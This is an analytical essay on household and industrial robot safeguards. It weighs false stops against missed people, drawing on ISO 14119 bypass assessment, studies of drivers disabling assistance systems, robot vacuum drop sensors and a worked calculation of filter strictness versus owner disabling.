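The assessment method comes from IFA, DGUV's research institute. The assessor lists every task people do on the machine, from test runs to removing metal shavings, and every operating mode. For each task in each mode, the assessor asks whether the machine's rules permit it and whether a worker can do it without bypassing the safeguard. If either answer is no, the machine is not safe, according to IFA's *A new app* (2018).

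The assessor also rates what a worker would gain by bypassing the safeguard. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020) reproduces the rating table, which has columns for working faster, seeing better, walking less and avoiding interruptions, among others. The assessor marks each gain 0 for none, + for minor or ++ for substantial. Even one minor gain counts as a sign of an incentive to bypass the safeguard.

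Suppose a factory robot keeps dropping boxes, and a technician needs to watch the gripper up close to find out why. She can't see it with the cell door closed, and the robot stops when she opens the door. The design fails because she can't do the task without bypassing the door switch. The designer could add a mode in which the robot moves slowly with the door open, but only while the technician holds down an enabling switch. She then has no reason to tape over the door switch, and the robot stops as soon as she lets go.

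If the designer can't remove the incentive, the standard calls for measures that make bypassing harder, such as hiding the switch or fixing it so that nobody can unscrew it. Removing the incentive comes first because a worker who still needs to bypass the guard will look for another way. Fortress Safety, which makes interlocks, comments in *ISO 14119 (2013)* that if designers concentrate on making bypassing harder, the problem "just moves elsewhere".

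The standard's list doesn't mention false alarms, although "avoidance of interruption" would cover them. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* extends the list to 72 possible incentives, including disturbance of the work by false alarms, trips and restarts. Four companies used the longer list to assess more than 40 combinations of a task and a safeguard. None of the results includes false alarms as an incentive. Most of the safeguards were fences, covers and door switches, which seldom require interpreting what is detected, so the results could well differ for a robot that stops for unidentified objects.

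### Alarms that are usually false

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or relying on it too much, from disuse, or neglecting or switching off automation that would help. The Uber operator who watched a television show while the car drove is an example of misuse, and a worker who disconnects a guard after too many needless stops is an example of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley saw false alarms as a common cause of disuse and pointed out that when the danger is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

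Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true, depending on the group. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, so those who heard mostly false alarms ignored most alarms.

If the kitchen robot stops for laundry and bags 100 times for each time it stops for a hidden child, an owner who behaved like these students would check only about one stop in a hundred. The comparison is rough, because the students couldn't easily find out whether an alarm was true, while an owner can often see at a glance that the heap is laundry. But the owner can't see what is under a blanket, and after 100 harmless heaps may not lift the blanket to check.

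False alarms don't always have this effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied nearly 500 real warnings of possible collisions in US air traffic control. Almost half were false, but the researchers found little sign that controllers who received more false warnings responded to fewer of them. Controllers are trained, can check a warning against their own radar display, and know that ignoring a real one could lead to a collision. A parent with a stalled robot has less reason to treat every stop as serious.

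### Drivers who switch off assistance

The most recent figures on disabling safeguards are for cars. They cover automatic emergency braking and lane assistance, which warns drivers or steers them back when they drift out of their lane.

The most reliable figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, because its researchers checked the settings instead of asking drivers. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) covers cars brought in for service around Washington, DC, in 2023. The study includes only systems that stay off after a driver switches them off.

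The other figures come from surveys. In *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, the British consumer group Which? gives the results of its January 2025 survey. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports on a survey of truck drivers. Carscoops reports on a British survey from summer 2026, commissioned by a group of car dealers.

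| Source | Sample | Lane assistance off | Automatic braking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | 2,384 US cars (293 for braking) | 13% | 7% |
| Which? | 1,561 UK car owners | 42% at least sometimes | 34% at least sometimes |
| ETSC | More than 500 German truck drivers | 56% | 5% |
| Carscoops | 1,350 UK motorists | Nearly 18% | 21.3% |

The rates vary partly because the studies measured different things. A driver who turns off lane assistance once a year on a narrow road counts in the Which? figure, but would probably have had it on when an IIHS researcher checked the car. Two Australian surveys also differ widely. Insurance Business' *New IAG study* reports that 60 percent of 2,024 drivers turn driver assistance off, while Suncorp's *New AAMI Crash Index research* reports that one in five drivers disabled their car's safety features.

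In three of the four studies in the table, drivers switched off lane assistance more than automatic braking, probably because lane assistance intervenes far more often in ordinary driving. In the Which? survey, half of the drivers who turned it off called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. One owner said her car swerved as it "corrected" her for crossing the centre line to pass parked cars.

In CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems study shows*, an engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, says that a system set to intervene sooner makes a car more insurable "but also more annoying to drive". The designer of a robot that treats everything as a person by default faces the same trade-off when setting how much evidence the robot needs to decide that something isn't one.

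Correct warnings can be annoying too. Only 14 percent of cars with an audible speeding alert had it switched on, compared with 70 percent of cars with a visual one. Some cars may have left the factory with the sound off, so the drivers hadn't necessarily disabled it. But a robot that stopped only for real people could still irritate its owner if it beeped loudly every time.

Better design seems to have helped. Lane assistance was on in 51 percent of cars in a 2016 IIHS study, compared with 87 percent in 2023. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes the increase partly to growing acceptance and partly to design changes. More cars now vibrate the steering wheel instead of beeping, and drivers more often have to go through a menu to turn the system off instead of pressing a button. These changes make the systems less annoying and harder to disable,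 much as ISO 14119 recommends for machines. The study can't separate the effects of the two design changes.

When a driver turns off lane assistance, it usually switches itself back on the next time the car starts, according to the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*. If safety guards on factory machines did the same, a worker who bypassed one to clear a jam would not leave it off for the next shift.

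### Vacuums that mistake a carpet for a staircase

The stair sensors on robot vacuums are a clear household example of a safeguard that stops for something harmless. They sit under the robot's front edge and keep it from driving down the stairs. A 2003 patent by iRobot, which makes the Roomba, describes an emitter that shines infrared light downwards and a detector beside it that points at the spot where the beam should meet the floor. The floor normally reflects light back into the detector. At the top of a staircase, the light passes through that spot and little of it returns, so the robot turns away.

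The sensor applies default-deny to the floor, because the robot may keep driving only if the sensor detects a floor ahead. A dark surface that reflects too little light can cause a false stop, as in the Veo system.

Suppose a robot's detector reads 1,500 over a pale floor, 40 over a black carpet and 10 over a staircase, and the robot treats any reading below 100 as a drop. It will never cross the carpet. The manufacturer could lower the limit to 25, but then a pale stair one step down might reflect enough light to pass as floor. Some black carpets cause no trouble because their dyes reflect infrared light well.

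Manuals for Eufy's RoboVac warn that the drop sensors work less well on reflective or very dark floors, and advise owners to put up physical barriers where the robot might fall. A vacuum whose drop sensors keep it from cleaning its owner's carpet fails IFA's test, because the owner can't get the job done without defeating the safeguard.

In forum posts and videos, some owners describe defeating the safeguard by sticking white paper, tape or foil over the sensors. The covering reflects the beam back, so the robot always detects a floor and will drive across the black carpet, but also off the top of the stairs. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how many people cover the sensors, or how many of them block the stairs first.

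iRobot also offers programmers an official way to do it. The company's specification for controlling its Create 2 robot, a Roomba for education and research, describes a "safe" mode, in which the robot stops when it detects a drop, and a "full" mode, which turns that protection off. This is useful in a laboratory, but it shows that an owner with some technical skill doesn't need tape.

### Rearranging the home, or giving up on the robot

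Most evidence about Roomba owners is about milder reactions. Sung and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 Roomba owners and found that some had moved furniture or tidied up so the robot could get around. These were committed owners, so we can learn little from the study about people who found the effort too much.

Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) gave Roombas to nine households and followed them for six months. Not all households made the robot a lasting part of their cleaning. Their decisions depended on whether it was useful enough compared with their ordinary vacuum cleaner and how well it fitted their home and routines. A robot that gets stuck or needs a tidy floor is less useful and fits in less well, but a sample of nine households is too small to show how much such problems contributed.

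A larger study, by de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017), placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and asked those who refused or stopped using them why. The researchers concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use at first, and useful for something people need to keep them interested. The robot was Karotz, a small rabbit-shaped device that talks and gives information but can't drive around. Its users can't have abandoned it for freezing while it drove, so the study shows that people give up on home robots for reasons unrelated to safety rules.

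Home humanoids are too new for comparable evidence on whether owners will disable safeguards after months of false stops. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, with deliveries planned from 2026. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, a 1X employee can operate it remotely with the owner's permission. This could make stops easier to tolerate, but it lets a stranger see into the home. 1X would also need enough staff to respond, which was the problem in the San Francisco blackout.

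### How much of this applies to a home robot?

The percentages from factories and cars don't transfer to the home. Factory workers have production targets, and in about 14 percent of the German cases their company expected them to bypass the guard. A parent putting away dishes has no such target and can more easily give up and do the job by hand. But nobody inspects a kitchen or trains the family. In the newer DGUV survey, respondents put the share of machines with bypassed safeguards at 37.1 percent in companies with fewer than 50 employees and 23.1 percent in large ones. A household has even less oversight than a small workshop, which may encourage people to disable safeguards.

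Drivers who switch off automatic braking can still brake themselves, but the owner of a household robot may be in another room. Once the robot's safeguard is off, there may be nobody watching for a child under a blanket. Disabling the safeguard might therefore be more dangerous on a robot than on a car, even if fewer robot owners do it. Whether a strict rule still prevents more injuries overall depends on how many people switch it off.

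The reasons people disable safeguards probably apply to household robots better than the rates at which they do it. Workers and drivers tend to disable safeguards that obstruct or annoy them, and some vacuum owners do too. People would likely do the same with a kitchen robot that stops needlessly, though a direct test would have to follow many households with robots that differ only in how often they stop.

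How easily an owner can defeat a safeguard also depends on what the robot takes as permission to move. White paper over a vacuum's cliff sensors works because the robot treats reflected light as evidence of a floor. If a robot must instead confirm that space is empty, taping over its depth camera would keep it from moving, because everything ahead would become unknown or blocked. To bypass the rule, its owner would need a setting that turns it off, or would have to tell the robot that each heap is safe. If the robot asks "Is anyone under that blanket?" ten times a day, its owner may start answering "no" without looking, which disables the safeguard as effectively as covering the vacuum's sensors.

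## Weighing false stops against missed people, with a worked example

If owners can switch off a safeguard that stops the robot too often, the strictest rule may not protect the most people. We can calculate when this happens using the example of the heap of cloth on the kitchen floor. The example uses invented numbers for the kitchen, its robot and its owner, and real numbers from experiments and standards.

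### One heap

Let p be the probability that the heap is a person, and H the expected harm of carrying on if it is. H already allows for the chance that a child wakes up and rolls clear. Let c be the cost of stopping, which is mostly a late dinner and an annoyed parent. Carrying on has an expected cost of pH, so the robot should stop if

pH > c

Suppose c = 1 and H = 10,000, so that one injury is as bad as 10,000 needless stops. The robot should then stop whenever p is above 1 in 10,000. If one heap in 100 hides a child, the expected harm is 100 from carrying on and 1 from stopping. Stopping would still be right if that estimate of p were 50 times too high, so default-deny is usually the better choice for a single decision.

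The answer changes when less is at stake. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) simulated robot arms with monitors that raise an alarm when a task seems to be failing. Stopping meant resetting the scene and trying again. Nobody could get hurt, and letting a failed attempt run to its time limit was counted as less than a quarter as bad as a reset. With that weighting, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it interrupted more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded.

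Stopping can also be dangerous, which raises c. The system in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) succeeded in 96.4 percent of its attempts to stop a humanoid robot in conditions unlike its training. A humanoid that fails to stop may fall on someone. If each failed stop in the kitchen counted as 100, a 3.6 percent failure rate would raise c from 1 to 4.6 and the threshold to about 1 in 2,200. The kitchen robot has wheels, so its c stays close to 1.

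### A year of heaps

Now suppose the robot makes f false stops a day, and each has a chance q of making the owner disable the safeguard for good. After t days, the safeguard is still on with a probability of about e^(−fqt). If hazards occur at a steady rate over T days, the share of them that occur while it is on is

(1 − e^(−fqT)) / (fqT)

A strict filter catches every hazard while it is on, but makes ten false stops a day. If each false stop has a 0.001 chance (q) of leading the owner to turn the filter off, fqT is 3.65 over a year. About 97 percent of owners would then have turned it off by the end of the year, and the filter would protect people from only 27 percent of the year's hazards.

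A looser filter ignores the objects least likely to be people. It makes one false stop a day and catches 95 percent of hazards while it is on. It is on for 84 percent of them, so it protects people from about 80 percent. The result flips when q is small:

| Chance that a false stop makes the owner disable the safeguard | Hazards covered by the strict filter | Hazards covered by the looser filter |
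|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 84% | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 95% |

The two filters protect equally well when q is about 1 in 32,000. At that rate, 11 percent of owners would disable the strict filter within a year. A manufacturer therefore doesn't need to measure q directly. With these values of f, the strict filter is better if fewer than about 11 percent of owners disable it in the first year. Surveys of factories and drivers often found higher rates, though these findings may not apply to homes.

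A short trial could give the wrong answer because, with q at 1 in 1,000, the strict filter protects more people for the first 11 days, before many owners have lost patience.

The formula also assumes that all owners have the same q. If half of them would never disable the safeguard and the other half had a q of 1 in 500, the average q would still be 1 in 1,000. The strict filter would then cover 57 percent of hazards and the looser one 81 percent.

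Repeated false stops also raise the threshold for a single stop. Suppose the safeguard would prevent one injury a year if it stayed on. Early in the year, each false stop carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing protection worth up to 10,000, which raises c by as much as 10. If c reaches 11, the robot should stop only when p is above about 1 in 900. A heap with a 1-in-100 chance of being a person still justifies a stop, but an object with a 1-in-5,000 chance no longer does.

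A designer can aim for a particular f and miss it. The robot monitor in *OGAM* (2026) is nominally set to falsely stop 5 percent of successful runs, or one a day for a robot that does 20 tasks a day. But when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their monitors to the same target, a simple one interrupted about 7 percent of successful attempts in new tests, and a learned one averaged 26.5 percent. The learned monitor would falsely stop the same robot about five times a day.

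### Objections to the calculation

The manufacturer could lock the safeguard so that owners can't turn it off, but frustrated owners may then stop using the robot altogether. If q is the chance that a false stop makes an owner give up on the robot, the same formula gives the share of the year the robot is in use, which is 27 percent with the strict filter and 84 percent with the looser one.

An abandoned robot hits nobody, so locking works if the only aim is to prevent injuries by robots. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of contact limits by Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), notes that a robot could trivially avoid unsafe behavior if its owner kept it switched off. But the owner then loses the robot's work, and the robot can't prevent other harm, such as a fire from an unattended pan.

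A milder lock would turn the safeguard back on every morning, as lane assistance usually does when a car starts. If q stayed at 1 in 1,000, the strict filter would then cover 99.5 percent of hazards. But owners who had to turn it off every day would probably look for a way to disable it permanently.

Any limit on acceptable risk implies a rate of exchange between injuries and stops, even for people who object to putting injury and inconvenience on one scale. Many people would deny that any number of late dinners could outweigh an injured child. But if inconvenience counted for nothing, the robot would have to stop whenever p was above zero, and p is never exactly zero, even for a tea towel, so they need a limit too.

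The comparison of the two filters avoids this problem because it counts only hazards. When q is 1 in 1,000, the looser filter is better on safety alone.

The calculation also ignores who is affected by each kind of error. The parent puts up with the false stops and decides whether to disable the safeguard, but a visiting child may suffer the injury. This is a good reason for someone other than the owner to set H. But the strict filter can still leave the child worse off. If she visits only on the last day of the year, it protects her in fewer than 3 percent of homes, while the looser one protects her in 66 percent. She would benefit most from a safeguard that the owner has to restore before guests arrive.

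The most serious practical objection is that p is hardest to estimate for things the robot has never seen before. According to the 2025 review *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots*, such robots often can't estimate how confident they should be in their decisions. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, a designer would also need to check about 30,000 heaps and find no one in any of them. At ten heaps a day, that would take one household about eight years, and the result might not apply to a new kind of object.

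For a single decision, a rough estimate is often enough. If p could be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the robot should stop. Even a 1 percent chance that p is as high as 1 in 10 makes the average at least 1 in 1,000, which is above the original threshold. Uncertainty about p is therefore a reason to stop, but the same reasoning applies to every unfamiliar object, so it also produces the frequent false stops that make owners disable the safeguard.

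### Slowing down or keeping clear

The robot can slow down instead of stopping or carrying on at the same speed. This reduces H, because impact energy grows with the square of speed and a person has more time to move away. Slowing down is also usually less disruptive than stopping.

Suppose that passing the heap slowly costs 0.2 in lost time and reduces H from 10,000 to 100. Comparing the expected costs of the three actions gives these ranges:

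| Chance that the object is a person | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below about 1 in 50,000 | Carry on |
| Between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 125 | Pass slowly |
| Above 1 in 125 | Stop |

With only two options, the robot had to stop for any object with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a person. The third option, slowing down, removes most of those stops, but the robot also slows for some objects it would otherwise have passed at full speed.

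Slowing down can make a robot worse at its job and create new hazards, such as a dropped plate. Robots that learn from human demonstrations also learn the speed of those demonstrations. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) slowed such robots by dividing each movement into smaller steps. On four real tasks, success fell from 93.8 percent at normal speed to 82.5 percent at half speed and 55.0 percent at one-fifth speed.

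Their remedy slows the robot less during delicate phases such as grasping, and its average success rate was 94.0 percent. But the robot may then move faster than the safety rule requires. In one set of simulations, a robot commanded to move at 0.3 times normal speed moved at 0.4 times on average. An impact at a speed too high by the same proportion would have about 1.8 times the intended energy.

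Widening the margin also reduces H, because the robot is less likely to reach a person who moves. But it makes the robot take a detour, and it fails when the room is too narrow, as many kitchens are for the two-metre margin.

It can also fail if the robot bases the margin on its detector's confidence. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) analysed 973 detections and found that confidence did not correspond to danger. A margin based on confidence alone would have been smallest for the closest and most safety-critical class of object. Another 89 detections had no usable confidence score. The system treated them as maximally uncertain and kept them, because some could have been real obstacles.

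### Asking, and how long to trust the answer

If looking from another angle doesn't help, the robot can ask whether anyone is under the blanket. Suppose p is 1 in 100, and an owner who lifts the blanket would miss a child 1 time in 1,000. A "no" after checking lowers p to about 1 in 100,000, and the robot can carry on. If the owner says "no" from another room without looking, p stays at 1 in 100.

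Asking also fails if nobody is home, and remote helpers can fall behind when many robots ask at once. Each question interrupts someone, so a robot that asks too often may annoy its owner as much as one that stops.

Remembering the answer reduces f, because the robot doesn't have to stop for the same heap each time it passes. But a child could crawl under the blanket after the owner has checked it, so the robot should trust the answer only until p rises back to the threshold.

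Suppose a child crawls under the blanket about once in every 1,000 daytime hours. After the owner's check, p rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 in a little over five minutes, so the robot would have to ask again almost every time it came back. At night, if the rate is once in 100,000 hours, the same rise takes about nine hours. Remembering the owner's answer therefore helps least when children are awake, which is also when the robot is likely to meet the most heaps.

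Besides expiring on a timer, the exemption should apply only to that heap and end early if the heap moves or changes shape. If the robot can watch the whole heap continuously, it can keep the exemption longer, because nobody can get under the blanket unnoticed.

### Moving gently enough to touch someone

The robot can also move so gently that touching a person would do little harm. This reduces H without requiring it to know whether anyone is there. In the contact model that Zanella and colleagues review, the energy a person's body has to absorb is

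E = ½ × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) × v²

where m_R is the effective mass of the robot, m_H that of the body part and v the speed of impact. If the person is trapped against something and can't move away, m_H is in effect infinite and the formula becomes E = ½ m_R v².

Suppose the kitchen robot weighs 40 kilograms and hits someone's forearm at 0.5 metres per second. A forearm has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, so it absorbs 0.24 joules if it is free to move. If it is trapped against a cupboard, it absorbs 5 joules.

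*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) lists the energy limits below, which come from the final draft of ISO 10218-2:2025. They are for contact with a blunt part of a robot. The last column applies them to the kitchen robot.

| Body part | Energy limit | Highest speed if the body part is trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.07 m/s |
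| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.16 m/s |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J | 0.25 m/s |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J | 0.27 m/s |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.28 m/s |

If the robot can't identify what is under the blanket, it has to treat it as a trapped face. At 0.07 metres per second, the last metre takes about 14 seconds, instead of 2 at the robot's usual speed. That delay matters little when putting away plates. Slowing only to 0.25 metres per second, which counted as slow under the speed rule described earlier, would leave the robot with 1.25 joules of kinetic energy, about 11 times the limit for the face. Thumm and colleagues criticize the draft standard for treating contact below that speed as safe, because heavy robots can still exceed the force limits.

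These limits come from tests in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure began to hurt, so they don't establish what is safe for a child. The 2025 standard doesn't cover household robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard puts the limit tables in an informative annex rather than among its requirements. ISO's standard for personal care robots, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), warned that no exhaustive and internationally recognized data existed on pain or injury limits for collisions. Its planned replacement considers the conditions for physical contact, but ISO's summary gives no numbers.

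A slow robot can still injure someone if it keeps pushing after contact, so it also has to detect the contact and back off. The shape of what it carries matters too, because a narrow edge concentrates the force. For a trapped body part, Thumm and colleagues set the limit for an edge at 0.02 joules, less than a twentieth of the limit for a blunt contact with the hand.

A cap on all of the robot's energy also slows movements that couldn't hit the person. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) limits only movement towards the expected contact. In one test, a total cap reduced a robot arm's peak speed from 0.61 to 0.14 metres per second, but with the directional cap the arm still reached 0.56. The kitchen robot knows where the heap is, so it could approach slowly and back away quickly. Backing away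 quickly would be unsafe if someone else were standing behind the robot.

### Experiments with graded responses

In a July 2025 version of their study, Thumm and colleagues compared several graded responses with a hard stop. They recorded six people doing five tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, then simulated a robot arm working in the same space. The table shows how much of its planned movement the arm completed, compared with an arm that had no safeguard.

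| Rule | Movement completed | Provably safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow down so that any contact stays within the energy limits | 92.6% | Yes |

A real robot completed 93.7 percent of the movement under the energy-limiting rule and 55.9 percent under the last-moment stop. Thumm and colleagues also made the arm press against a measuring device that imitated trapped body parts. They tested four tool shapes on each of five body parts, five times each, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit.

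Part of the energy-limiting rule's advantage, though, comes from allowing contact that should be harmless, whereas the two stopping rules prevent a moving robot from touching anyone.

The gap was smaller in a factory trial. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran an unfenced two-armed robot on a motor production line for just over five hours. It slowed to 70 percent of normal speed when someone came near and stopped if they entered its workspace. Using recordings from the production of ten motors, they estimated that this rule added 9 percent to production time, and that stopping the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table would have added 23 percent.

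At the reduced speed, the robot's impact energy was at most 0.295 joules, within the limit for a hand but 2.7 times the limit for a face. Because energy is proportional to the square of speed, Kim and colleagues could meet the face limit by slowing the robot to about 43 percent of its normal speed. They didn't test how much production time that would add.

Intervening early and gently can reduce a robot's task performance less than intervening rarely. The shield in *X-Safe* (2026) slows a robot arm as it approaches an unsafe area. It intervened 54 percent of the time and reduced task performance by 7 percent. An earlier shield, which intervened only when the planned movement would lead to a collision, did so 22.5 percent of the time but reduced performance by 20 percent. With X-Safe, the arm was in collision for 0.02 percent of the simulated time.

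A gentler response to alarms also helped in *RESCUE*. Having the robot pause, pull back and try again after an alarm, instead of resetting the whole task, cut the extra penalty to between a third and a thirteenth. Even so, on the two main tests, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

Correcting a robot's movements can also fail to prevent many collisions. The shield in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.6 to 27.3 percent, while task success stayed at about 62 percent. The paper doesn't compare the shield with a hard stop, which might have prevented more collisions but let the robot complete fewer tasks.

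The best results in Thumm and colleagues' study also depended on a motion-tracking system that located each part of a person's body, so the robot could slow down a lot near a face and less near an arm. When the robot had no way to tell whether a contact would trap someone, it completed 82.3 percent of the movement instead of 92.6 percent. The kitchen robot would lose more because it can't tell whether the heap contains a face, an arm or only shirts, so it would have to apply the strictest limit to the whole heap.
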